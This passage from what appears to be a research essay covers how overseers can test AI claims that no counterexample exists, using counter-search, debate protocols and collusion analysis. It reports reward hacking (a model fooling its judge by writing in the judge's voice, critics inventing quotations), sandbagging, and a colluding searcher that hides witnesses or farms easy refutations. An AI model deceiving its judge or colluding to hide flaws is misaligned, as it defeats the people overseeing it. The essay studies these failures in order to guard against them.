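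All five models are now several generations old, so REFUTE is useful mainly as a record of where the ability started. *Learning to Disprove*, from March 2026, tried to improve that ability by training. Suitable examples were scarce, so the researchers made their own by removing conditions from true theorems. For example, the theorem that a prime number greater than 2 is odd becomes false without "greater than 2", because 2 is a counterexample, or without "prime", because 4 is. This turned about 322,000 theorems into 575,000 practice problems. Some have no counterexample, because a theorem may still be true without the removed condition.

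The problems were so hard that models rarely received the reward for a full solution, so the researchers added a partial reward. Any counterexample to the weakened statement must violate the missing condition, or else the original theorem would be false. If the missing condition is that a prime be greater than 2, a model that proposes 1 has violated the condition but hasn't found a prime. It receives 0.2 for proving the violation and would receive another 0.8 for proving that it had a real counterexample. On practice problems set aside for testing, the partial reward raised the first-attempt success rate from about 43 to 49 per cent.

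The trained system combined two small models, with 8 and 7 billion parameters. On the first attempt, it found and formally proved counterexamples for 222 of 1,058 problems taken from textbooks of counterexamples, while the best existing prover solved 127. With nine attempts, the trained system solved 302 and the existing prover 224. Training on refutation helped, but about 70 per cent of the problems remained unsolved after nine attempts. Some of those may have been impossible because a program had translated them wrongly.

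Both studies used statements that people knew or strongly suspected were false, so the studies measure whether a searcher can find a witness that probably exists. Estimating the detection probability requires this measurement, but the studies cover only contest programs and textbook mathematics.

### The mathematical disproofs of 2026

Larger models have since refuted famous conjectures. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. This was a claim of absence, that no arrangement of n points in the plane has many more than n pairs exactly one unit apart. (More precisely, for any ε > 0, there are at most n^(1 + ε) such pairs once n is large enough.) On 19 July, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had discovered using Claude Fable 5. That conjecture holds that a polynomial map has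 a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. An explicit map is a convenient witness because a judge can calculate the determinant and then confirm, for instance, that two different points land in the same place.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao about this kind of evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Outsiders often don't know how many other problems a model tried, what the attempts cost, or how much a mathematician steered the search.

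The disproof of the sum-product conjecture is much better documented. The conjecture concerns how many different sums and products you can get by adding or multiplying any two members of a set. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums and 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that no large set keeps both counts well below the maximum. Four mathematicians, inspired by the unit distance result, disproved this for real numbers without an AI.

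Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, then tested whether a model could have done the same. He used a version of GPT-5.5 Pro from 23 April 2026, before the human proof existed, and turned off its tools and web search. In three prompts, he asked it for a plan, a full proof and a critical review. The model produced a correct disproof in seven of eight trials, and in the eighth it pointed out the gap it couldn't close. Trials averaged about 132,000 reasoning tokens.

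Huang told the model that the conjecture was false but gave no hints about the method. His prompt stated the disproof as a theorem and added that somebody had recently proved it and that mathematicians accepted the result. In a published transcript, GPT-5.5 Pro disproved the conjecture after another user supplied the unit distance proof and told the model to use the same approach. Alpöge announced that an agent based on Claude Mythos had found a disproof on its own, but has not reported the agent's success rate or cost.

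Huang suggests that if nobody knew whether the conjecture was true, one could run separate attempts to prove and disprove it, using about twice the computation. A searcher testing a claim of absence has to argue only one side, but it has no assurance that a witness exists, and this may matter more than the doubled computation. A model told that a disproof exists has good reason to keep going after its first plan fails. All eight of Huang's trials included that assurance, so they don't show how often the model would succeed without it.

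### How often such searches succeed

Three studies from 2026 fixed their lists of conjectures in advance and counted the failures as well.

| Study | Conjectures | Typical budget per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 famous open problems | Up to $300 and 72 hours | GPT-6 Astra solved 2, four other models none |
| *OEIS Open* | 492 about integer sequences | Up to $50 | Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 |
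| Jenne and colleagues | 200 drawn at random from recent papers | About $0.41 to $1.71 in each of up to three passes | 70 proposed counterexamples and 55 proposed proofs |

Bloom runs a website of Erdős's problems and chose the 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean. At this budget, the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, settled two of the 68, proving one and disproving the other. Adamczewski and Bloom then made many further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with a larger budget. Including the original run, the attempts cost over $220,000 and settled five conjectures, two of them by disproof. They also tried 56 of the remaining conjectures between two and five times each, without success.

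The results varied much more between conjectures than between attempts on the same one. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, for $47 to $271 each. It disproved problem 1 in two of four attempts, for $405 and $1,384. This difference fits the earlier distinction between easy and hard witnesses.

Both disproofs also show how the logical asymmetry can weaken. Problem 74 was whether certain nearly two-colourable graphs could need infinitely many colours, however strict the limit on their defects. GPT-6 Astra's counterexample was one very strict limit, but to show that it worked, the model had to prove an absence, namely that no graph within that limit needs more than three colours. In problem 1, Erdős asked how tightly one can pack whole numbers if all their subsets must have different sums. The disproof shows that tighter packings exist than his conjecture allowed, but not how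 large a set has to be before one appears. In both cases, the judge needs a formal proof because there is no single object to check with a quick calculation.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports much higher success rates on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30 per cent of them with a limit of $50 each. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 per cent of a random sample of 100 with a limit of $200. These figures combine proofs and disproofs, so the rate of refutation is lower. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention. For nearly half, the encyclopedia entry lists no outside links or references, and one prolific mathematician proposed more than a third of them all.

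The random sample by Jenne and colleagues has the highest rate of refutation, with proposed counterexamples to 35 per cent of the conjectures. Some, such as the trivial group, which has only one element, and a graph with a single vertex, seem to exploit a missing condition. Other runs of the same models reviewed the results, and the researchers looked through those reviews for obvious problems, but no expert has checked the mathematics. Still, the researchers reasonably point out that a conjecture in a recent paper may be one that nobody has yet tried to refute.

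I think these rates differ so much mainly because people had already searched harder for counterexamples to some conjectures than to others. Mathematicians had worked on most of the Erdős problems for decades, so any remaining counterexample was likely to be hard to find. All of these conjectures came from people, so none of the results shows how often a second AI would find something that a first AI had searched for and reported absent.

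For that purpose, an overseer should use the claimant's record on earlier claims rather than any of these rates. If the claimant searched competently, it has already ruled out the counterexamples that are easy to find, so a refutation should be rarer than in a sample of untested conjectures. If its searches were as poor as the robot agent's, refutations could be far more common.

### How much the searcher should spend

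None of these studies varied the searcher's budget relative to a claimant's, so the argument below is inference. Its only measured input is a trend from *OEIS Open*, where spending ten times as much raised the share of conjectures solved by about ten percentage points. At that rate, doubling the budget would add about three points.

If the detection probability rises in the same way, the overseer should double the budget only when three extra percentage points of detection are worth the added cost. If there is an even chance that a claim is false, and accepting a false claim would cost $100,000, three extra points are worth 0.03 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $1,500. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 is therefore worthwhile, but going from $2,000 to $4,000 is not. If the claim has only a 5 per cent chance of being false, three points are worth $150, and the overseer should stop much earlier.

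This calculation doesn't include the claimant's effort. A mistake about a claim can have serious consequences even if the claimant put no effort into it, so a fixed ratio such as "match the claimant's effort" would sometimes result in no search at all.

The claimant's budget does help predict what more searching will achieve. If the claimant spent $1,000 on an honest search and the searcher continues from where it stopped with the same method, the *OEIS Open* trend implies that another $100 would add about 0.4 points of detection, another $1,000 would add three, and another $9,000 would add ten. A small continuation of a large search therefore adds very little unless the searcher does something different.

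Starting from scratch may do better than this estimate if luck played a large part in the first search. When the robot agent repeated its campaign, it solved the tasks behind six of eleven false claims. GPT-6 Astra proved one Erdős conjecture in only one of three attempts. A sensible plan is to spend part of the budget on a fresh run and most of the rest on methods not in the record.

If the claimant searched little or not at all, the first few dollars spent on a second search are the most useful. In the study by Jenne and colleagues, the first pass cost about $1 per conjecture and produced 49 of the 70 proposed counterexamples. An overseer with many claims could run a cheap search on each, then pay for longer searches where a mistake would have serious consequences.

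The overseer can also discourage careless claims by checking a random sample and penalising the claimant for each one the searcher refutes. If the overseer checks one claim in ten and the searcher refutes half of the false claims in that sample, they will catch one false claim in twenty. To deter false claims, the penalty would then have to be more than 19 times what the claimant gains from a false claim that goes unnoticed. For a model in training, the gain and the penalty would be changes in its reward. But a penalty this large might also teach the model to stop reporting true absences, so the overseer would need to reward those as well.

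A larger budget can sometimes make up for a weaker searcher. On the sample of 100 integer-sequence conjectures, the two newest models led the previous generation by only a few percentage points, less than a tenfold increase in spending would add. On the Erdős problems, the four models other than GPT-6 Astra solved nothing, so their results don't show how much more money they would have needed, or whether any amount would have been enough. An overseer can test whether a larger budget helps by having the weaker model search for planted witnesses at two budgets, one ten times the other. If the model finds no more of them with the larger budget, the overseer needs a different searcher.

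## What debate between two AIs can guarantee about a claim of absence

Even with a large budget, a searcher working alone has to find the witness without help. In a debate, the claimant helps somewhat, because it has to break its claim into smaller ones and defend whichever one the searcher attacks. A judge who could never check the whole claim might then settle the dispute by checking one small part. Theorists have worked out when this is enough to catch a false claim, and claims of absence are close to the worst case.

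### How a debate narrows a claim down

For example, suppose the claimant in a recursive debate says that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 99. The claimant splits this into ten smaller claims, one for each block of ten numbers, and says that all ten are true. The opponent picks the block from 40 to 49. The claimant splits this into claims about single numbers, and the opponent picks n = 40, where the formula gives 1681. To defend the claim that 1681 is prime, the claimant has to say that no whole number from 2 to 41 divides it. After two more splits, the only claim left is that 41 does not divide 1681. The judge does one division, finds that 41 does divide 1681, and rules against the claimant.

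Here the opponent could have given "41 × 41" at the start. Splitting is useful mainly when the judge can't check a witness all at once. If the opponent said that some number's Collatz sequence grows forever, for example, its evidence would be a long proof, and the two sides would have to narrow their dispute to a single step of it. This takes few rounds, since twenty rounds of halving reduce a claim about a million cases to a claim about one.

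The scheme depends on the opponent picking a part that is false. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The class includes any claim that no witness of moderate length exists, as long as the judge can check a witness quickly. But an opponent with unlimited computing power could find such a witness by trying every possibility, so for these claims the theorem assumes an opponent that has no difficulty with the search. Li, Xun and colleagues point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) that real debaters may find it much harder to identify the false part than to produce the parts.

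### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Barnes with an example about factoring that is a claim of absence.

Suppose x is the product of two randomly chosen primes, each hundreds of digits long. The claimant says that x is prime, meaning that it has no factor between 1 and x. It splits the range into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that this is false, because it can quickly test whether x is prime without finding a factor. (One simple test uses the fact that if p is an odd prime, 2^(p − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Since 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 15, 15 is not prime.) But the opponent needs to know a factor to choose the right interval, and nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers. If it guesses, it will almost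 certainly choose an interval without a factor, and the claimant will win with a false claim.

This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both sides know it contains an error but neither can feasibly find it. The claimant doesn't need to know the factors either, so it can make the argument with almost no effort. In this example the judge could run the primality test itself. But most arguments have no such test, and the judge only hears the opponent insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent would also say about a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

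Doubly-efficient debate, a remedy from 2024, requires the claimant to write out its whole argument in a form that a person could judge. The judge rules on only one step, but the debaters must still work through all of them. For a claim of absence, the written argument would be a full proof or a complete record of the search, which may be far too long to write.

### An opponent that only has to say how unsure it is

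In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It gives probabilities, and the claimant has to find a mistake in them:

1. The claimant answers the question yes or no, and the opponent gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The claimant splits its claim into parts, and the opponent gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
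3. The claimant picks one part and says whether the opponent's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The two sides split that part in the same way, and the rules compare the opponent's earlier probability for it with the one that its new estimates imply.
5. Once a part is small enough, the judge rules on it, and the rules compare the ruling with the opponent's last probability.

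The claimant earns points for correctly identifying the direction of the opponent's error, and more points for a larger error. The opponent loses the same number of points.

In the factoring example, suppose the claimant splits the range up to the square root of x into 100 intervals, exactly one of which contains a factor. The opponent can give each interval a 99 per cent chance of being empty and also say that exactly one is not empty. These statements are consistent, and together they imply the opponent's original claim that x is certainly not prime. The claimant will almost certainly pick an empty interval, so the opponent's figure is wrong by only one percentage point. Splitting again makes the error smaller still. The claimant therefore gains almost nothing from its obfuscated argument.

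Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that these rules are sound and complete. Soundness means that a claimant can't gain from wrong answers. For any claimant, there is an opponent, using only moderately more computing, that keeps the claimant's average reward roughly in proportion to how often it is right. A claimant that is right 60 per cent of the time, for instance, averages at most slightly more than 60 per cent of the reward guaranteed to an honest one. Completeness means that an honest claimant earns this guaranteed reward against any opponent, however powerful, provided that it can answer every part it creates and its argument is stable.

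An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, it has stability ρ if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, so a lower ρ is better. Without stability, an opponent could defeat a true claim by doubting every part a little. If an argument has 100 parts that must all be true, the opponent can say that exactly one is wrong, with a 1 per cent chance for each. On that account the conclusion is certainly false, although no part's probability is off by more than one percentage point, so ρ is 100.

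An honest opponent would give those same probabilities against the obfuscated argument about x. The protocol can't distinguish a true claim with an unstable argument from a false claim, so it rejects both. This errs on the side of safety, but an honest claimant may lose even when the claim of absence is true.

The overseer can raise the permitted ρ to 100, but this shrinks the honest claimant's guaranteed reward, which is 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With two rounds, the guaranteed reward falls from 1/64 at ρ = 4 to one millionth at ρ = 100, which is too small to be much use in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that getting a useful signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates. For a claim of this form, that is no better than using an opponent that picks parts at random.

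The soundness result also has practical gaps. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. The proof shows that a good opponent exists by describing how to build it, but the construction needs to know the true answers, so nobody could carry it out. Training would have to find such an opponent some other way. The opponent's computing bill also grows about eightfold with each extra part in a split, which rules out splitting a claim 100 ways at once. (The original version had a more basic fault. It defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each part on its own.)

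### Claims of absence that the theorem leaves out

The main results cover only questions for which both answers have a proof that the judge could check, given enough time. If a claim of absence is false, a witness is such a proof. If it is true, there must be a proof of manageable length that no witness exists. The claim that a number is prime qualifies, because every prime has a short proof that it is prime. The claim that a logical formula has no solution may not qualify, since specialists think some unsolvable formulas have no reasonably short proof that they are unsolvable. "No training recipe will fix this model" qualifies only if someone could write down evidence that the judge would accept as conclusive, and a list of failed recipes would not be enough.

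A debate examines only a small part of a proof, so the proof can be too long for the judge to read. But a formal proof fails if any one of its steps is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a natural way to split such a proof, which is to claim separately that each half is correct and then split each half again. Because one wrong step makes the whole proof wrong, even a claimant with a complete proof of absence ends up with an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for conclusions that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence.

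### One false part in ten thousand

Li and colleagues' protocol handles the same stable arguments with simpler rules. The claimant splits its claim into parts and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent draws a part at random, with odds it has calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part. The opponent doesn't have to know which parts are false.

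Those odds come from fractional block sensitivity, a measure of how easily a few false parts could overturn a conclusion without being noticed. Some sets of parts would reverse the conclusion if the claimant were wrong about every part in the set. Each part gets a weight, so that the weights in every such set add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ. If the conclusion is false, an opponent that draws parts in proportion to these weights has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a false part.

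Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that most published papers support some assumption. Suppose the claimant says that 66 of 99 papers do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong for the claim to be false, so a weight of 1/17 for each is enough. The total weight is 66/17, or just under 4, and it approaches 4 for a two-thirds majority as the number of papers grows. If the claimant says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one wrong paper reverses the conclusion, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1.

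A claim that nothing is there has the same weakness. If it means that each of n regions is empty, then each region is a part of the argument, and a mistake about any one of them can reverse the conclusion. Every part therefore needs a weight of 1, for a total of n. This is the highest total possible for an argument with n parts, because a weight of 1 for every part is always enough.

| Argument | Errors needed to reverse it | Fractional block sensitivity | Chance that one random check finds an error |
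|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree, so most do | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, so most do | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| All 100 regions are empty, so nothing is there | 1 | 100 | at least 1% |

With d rounds of splitting, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. Li and colleagues don't apply this bound to claims of absence, so the following arithmetic is not theirs. Suppose a claimant splits its claim into 100 regions and each region into 100 parts, and just one of the 10,000 parts is false. A challenge that picks a region at random, and then a part within it, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the false part. For a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the opponent would need about 30,000 random challenges, since many would land on parts it had already checked. The judge could be certain after checking each of the 10,000 parts once, so the debate saves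 no work.

Two rounds with a sensitivity of 4 in each would need only 47 challenges for the same confidence, however many papers there were.

Splitting the claim more gradually doesn't help. If the claimant halves the range each time, reaching a single part takes 13 or 14 rounds, and the chance of picking the right half every time is still roughly 1 in 10,000. If the split exceeds a sensitivity limit set by the overseer, the claimant loses immediately, even when its claim of absence is true.

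Debate can still save work inside a region. Suppose a claimant argues that each of 100 regions is empty, using 99 pieces of evidence per region, and says that two thirds of them favour its case. If the case for one region is false, a random challenge has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching that region and then about a 1 in 4 chance of hitting a false piece of evidence, or about 1 in 400 overall, although there are 9,900 pieces in all. The opponent has to cover every region but doesn't have to check all the evidence in each.

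The claimant could also make a weaker claim, such as that at most 1 per cent of 10,000 regions contain a witness. For that to be false, at least 101 regions would have to contain one. The sensitivity drops to 10,000/101, or about 99, so about 300 random checks are enough, as with the spot checks of a search record. Knowing that witnesses are rare may be enough for a program, but it doesn't help with a conjecture.

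A cleverer protocol would not do much better under Li and colleagues' assumptions. They prove that if a checker may ask m questions, someone can always place the false parts so that its chances of accepting the false claim and the true one differ by at most m/ρ^d, where ρ^d is the number of regions. With 10,000 regions and 100 questions, the two chances differ by no more than one percentage point. A checker that is right 95 per cent of the time in both cases needs at least 9,000 questions. The limit arises because any plan leaves some region that the checker rarely looks at, and the witness may be there. It holds even if the opponent is honest, works with the judge, sees every part of the argument in advance and can question the claimant freely.

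The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in other ways. Its guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for either side, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent's winning strategy can depend on the claimant's in complicated ways, which makes it harder to train.

### Searchers that do not have to ask the judge

Li and colleagues' lower bound assumes that the only way to learn whether a part is true is to ask for a judgement on it, and that no two parts lead to the same question. These assumptions are reasonable when the parts are matters of human judgement, such as whether a paper's method is sound, but many claims of absence don't have parts of that kind.

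If the claim is about a program, the opponent can run the program on a million inputs and show the judge only the one that fails. Each run checks one part of the claim, so a claim with more parts still needs more runs. But a run may take a fraction of a second, while a person might need several minutes to judge the same part. The opponent may therefore be able to check every part of a claim that would take a human judge years.

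A searcher may not need to check every part of a claim if the parts are related. Suppose a claimant says that the number 7 does not appear in a list of a million numbers. If the list is in order, the searcher can look at the middle number, discard the half that can't contain a 7, and repeat, which settles the claim in about 20 look-ups. If the list is in no particular order, the searcher may need to look at all million. The claim has a million parts in both cases, but in an ordered list each number gives information about the others. The lower bound doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the false parts could be anywhere and that the other parts give no clue to where they are. The searcher that realised that 41 divides n² + n + 41 whenever 41 divides n used structure in the same way.

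Structure doesn't always help enough. Known factoring methods are much faster than trying every possible factor, but still far too slow for x.

Li and colleagues conclude that better debate protocols will have to relax the assumption that judgement is available only by asking the judge. Much stronger protocols exist in theory for a verifier that can examine how a computation works, but Li and colleagues doubt that these would carry over to human judgement, which would more or less require reading the code that implements it. But for a claim about a program or a formal proof, the judge may itself be a program whose code anyone can read. Better guarantees therefore look more likely for claims of absence about programs and proofs than for claims that no method works or that a drug has no effect.

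Without such structure, an overseer has to rely on the search's detection probability. Debate is still useful for smaller disputes within the search, such as whether a claimed witness meets the conditions or whether the argument about one region holds. It would also make sense to ask the opponent for a probability for each region, as in prover-estimator debate, and to search the most doubtful regions first.

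### What happened when real models debated

None of the experiments below gave the debaters an explicit claim of absence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closest, because many of its tasks were programming-contest problems. Claiming that a program is correct means claiming that no permitted input makes it fail, and a critic could respond with an input that does.

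One model proposed an answer and argued for it, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The gains in this table are in macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally. The last column shows how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the answer for itself.

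| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
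| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. (With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.) In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking answers itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Even so, a judge assessing a claim of absence should run the input that the critic proposes instead of weighing how convincing the critic sounds.

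Further argument made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who had heard only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. The critics' mistakes were mostly failures to spot a wrong answer, not invented flaws, so an opponent of this kind is more likely to miss a witness than to make one up.

Training changed that. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the basic arrangement, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. It soon learned to fool the judge, for example by writing comments in the judge's voice, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In debate, the same model played both the solver and a critic,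 and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

The critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy on held-out test problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model rewarded directly for right answers. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability is more useful than the higher peak because nobody has an answer key for real claims of absence, so an overseer wouldn't know when to stop training.

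But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic routinely made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. They think debate training teaches players to fool the judge by default, unless something restricts them.

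Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. This is a serious drawback in a searcher, because when the claim of absence is true, the overseer needs an honest report that the search found nothing, and an opponent rewarded only for winning has no reason to give one. The overseer can avoid relying on the opponent's word by treating the search as having found nothing whenever no witness passes the judge's check.

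### When one debater is better than the other

The theorems show that an opponent can win with roughly the claimant's computing power, but they establish little about an opponent that is worse at arguing or at the subject. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what happens with such an opponent. The study used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In each pair, one model was right about 65 per cent of the time and the other about 35 per cent. Two much weaker models acted as judges.

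When the two models argued for fixed positions, the judges chose the right answer 49.2 per cent of the time on average. Tossing a coin would have scored 50, and always siding with the better model would have scored about 65. On one set of especially hard questions, accuracy with one pair of debaters and one judge fell to 32.6 per cent, so that judge chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. Judges that read arguments from the two models, with no exchange between the models, averaged 57.0 per cent.

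Jiang and colleagues also let the models change their positions and look together for the point on which they disagreed, which raised the average to 62.1 per cent. The models ended up agreeing in at least 96 per cent of cases, and a judge almost always accepted whatever they agreed on. Accepting their agreement is fine if both models are honest, as the experiment assumed, but it gives the judge little protection if they cooperate to mislead it. Stronger judges, however, did about three points better with ordinary debate.

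A gap in skill can also open during training. When Kenton and colleagues kept the critic fixed while the solver kept learning, the results were similar to training with no critic, or worse. When they matched critics from slightly different stages of training against the same solver, the later critic tended to win more often during roughly the first quarter of training. Who wins therefore depends partly on how much each AI has trained, and a critic that was once good enough to challenge a solver may not be good enough after the solver has trained further.

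A debater can also know the truth and still lose. In another of their experiments, the critic learned from the correct answers to tell good solutions from bad ones, but it made only slow progress when its task was to convince the judge of the truth. An overseer that uses debate to test claims of absence should use planted witnesses to measure two rates: how often the opponent finds one, and how often the judge accepts it after hearing the claimant's objections. If the opponent finds 90 per cent and the judge accepts 70 per cent of those, the detection probability is 0.63, not 0.9. For a claim with an even chance of being false, the chance that a witness exists after the claimant wins is then 27 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if the judge accepted every witness the opponent found.

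## Collusion between the AI that claims and the AI that searches

All the detection probabilities so far assume that the searcher is trying to find the witness. But it might find the witness and say nothing, or avoid the places where it expects to find one, because it and the claimant both do better if the false claim stands. The two models are then colluding, which means they act together in a way that misleads the judge, whether or not they communicate.

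Two honest models can also let a false claim pass because both overlook the same witness. This shared error has different remedies from collusion. A much larger reward might get a colluding searcher to report the witness, but it can't help a searcher that is unable to find it.

Collusion is unusually hard to detect in a counter-search because the searcher only has to fail. A dishonest claimant has to defend its claim, and an opponent that invents a flaw has to get it past the judge's check. But a colluding searcher can do eight hours of sensible work, leave out one step, and hand in a log that looks just like one from an honest search of a true claim. Planted witnesses expose a searcher that reports nothing, but not one that recognises them and reports only those.

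Suppose an honest search would find an existing witness 90 per cent of the time, and the overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the searcher is colluding and will report nothing. The overall chance of detection is then 81 per cent. If the claim had an even chance of being false before the search, an empty search leaves a 16 per cent chance that a witness exists, compared with 9 per cent if the searcher were certainly honest. More runs can lower the 16 per cent figure, but only to about 9 per cent, because a colluding model can stay silent every time.

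### Deals, silent cooperation and easy refutations

Two models that review each other's claims could make a deal, each promising to pass the other's work. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies agents in nearly this position, which submit verdicts on each other's work and must base each verdict on the partner's complete log. It counts an exchange as an agreement if one agent promises to accept and the other promises the same in reply, or if both adopt a common rule for accepting. A one-sided offer doesn't count. The paper mainly studies whether such collusion persists after the incentive disappears or a new partner arrives. If a deal can outlast its cause, the overseer should repeat the affected searches with fresh models as well as correct the rewards.

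Two copies of a model can collude tacitly, without exchanging messages, because they have the same aims and each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. Suppose both would prefer that nobody fix a certain security flaw. One copy reports that there is no flaw. The other finds it, realises that it would have made the same report, and keeps quiet. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list this kind of coordination between separate runs of one system among the things that could defeat their argument.

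Collusion can also produce too many refutations. The claimant makes false claims that are easy to refute, and the searcher collects the rewards. If the searcher earns 10 points for a witness and the claimant loses only 2, the pair gains 8 points each time.

The overseer pays for useless work and also overestimates the searcher. If the searcher refutes 99 of 100 false claims that are easy to refute and 5 of 10 that are difficult, its overall detection rate is about 95 per cent. If a difficult claim has an even chance of being false before the search, and the search finds nothing, an overseer using the overall rate would put the chance that a witness exists at 5 per cent, when it is actually 33 per cent. The two AIs cannot profit together if the claimant loses at least as much as the searcher gains. The overseer should also calculate detection rates from witnesses that the claimant did not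 supply.

### When silence pays

Suppose the searcher has found a witness against a false claim. If it reports the witness and the judge confirms it, the searcher gains 10 points and the claimant loses 10. If the searcher doesn't report it, neither side gets any points, but both models may benefit in some other way if the claim stands.

| Benefit to each model from silence | Payoffs if the searcher reports (claimant, searcher) | Payoffs if it stays silent (claimant, searcher) | What a self-interested searcher does |
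|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10, +10 | 0, 0 | Reports |
| 4 | −10, +10 | +4, +4 | Reports if the two meet only once |
| 15 | −10, +10 | +15, +15 | Stays silent |

With no other benefit, the game is zero-sum, so no deal can leave both better off, and the motive for collusion disappears.

With a benefit of 4, the pair gets 8 points in total if the searcher stays silent and none if it reports. In a single meeting, the searcher still does better by reporting, which earns it 10 points instead of 4. But suppose the two meet repeatedly, with roles assigned at random, and the searcher always finds a witness. Each model then averages 4 points per meeting if both stay silent and 0 if both report. Assuming that one report ends the cooperation for good, a searcher that reports now gains 6 extra points but loses an average of 4 in each later meeting. If each meeting leads to another with probability δ, the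 searcher can expect δ/(1 − δ) more meetings, so silence is the better choice when 4δ/(1 − δ) > 6, or δ > 0.6. The overseer can lower δ by pairing each claimant with a different searcher each time. This works less well with copies of one model, because a copy may treat any other copy as the same partner.

With a benefit of 15, the searcher has no reason to report even once.

Overseers may create the shared benefit by accident, for example by giving both models a bonus when a project passes review on time. They can remove that bonus, but they have less control over what the models value outside the game. If both models want a certain program to be released, zero-sum points won't make the searcher report the program's faults unless it values the points more than the release. A larger reward helps, but overseers don't know how large it must be. Points also shape a model's behavior mainly during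 training, and afterwards it may pursue whatever aims training left it with.

### What clever reward rules can achieve

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies what rewards and permissions can achieve when the overseer knows neither what an AI wants nor what it can do. It assumes that an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one. A searcher can deliberately miss a planted witness, but it can't find one that is beyond its ability, except by luck. Its score on planted witnesses is therefore a lower limit on what it can do, but doesn't predict what it will do when it has a reason not to report a witness.

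Their first application is to sandbagging. An overseer tests an AI and then sets a cap between 0 and 1 on its actions, such as a spending limit. The AI's bias is how far it would overshoot the action the human wants. In this model, the ideal cap is the smaller of the AI's capability and 1 minus its bias.

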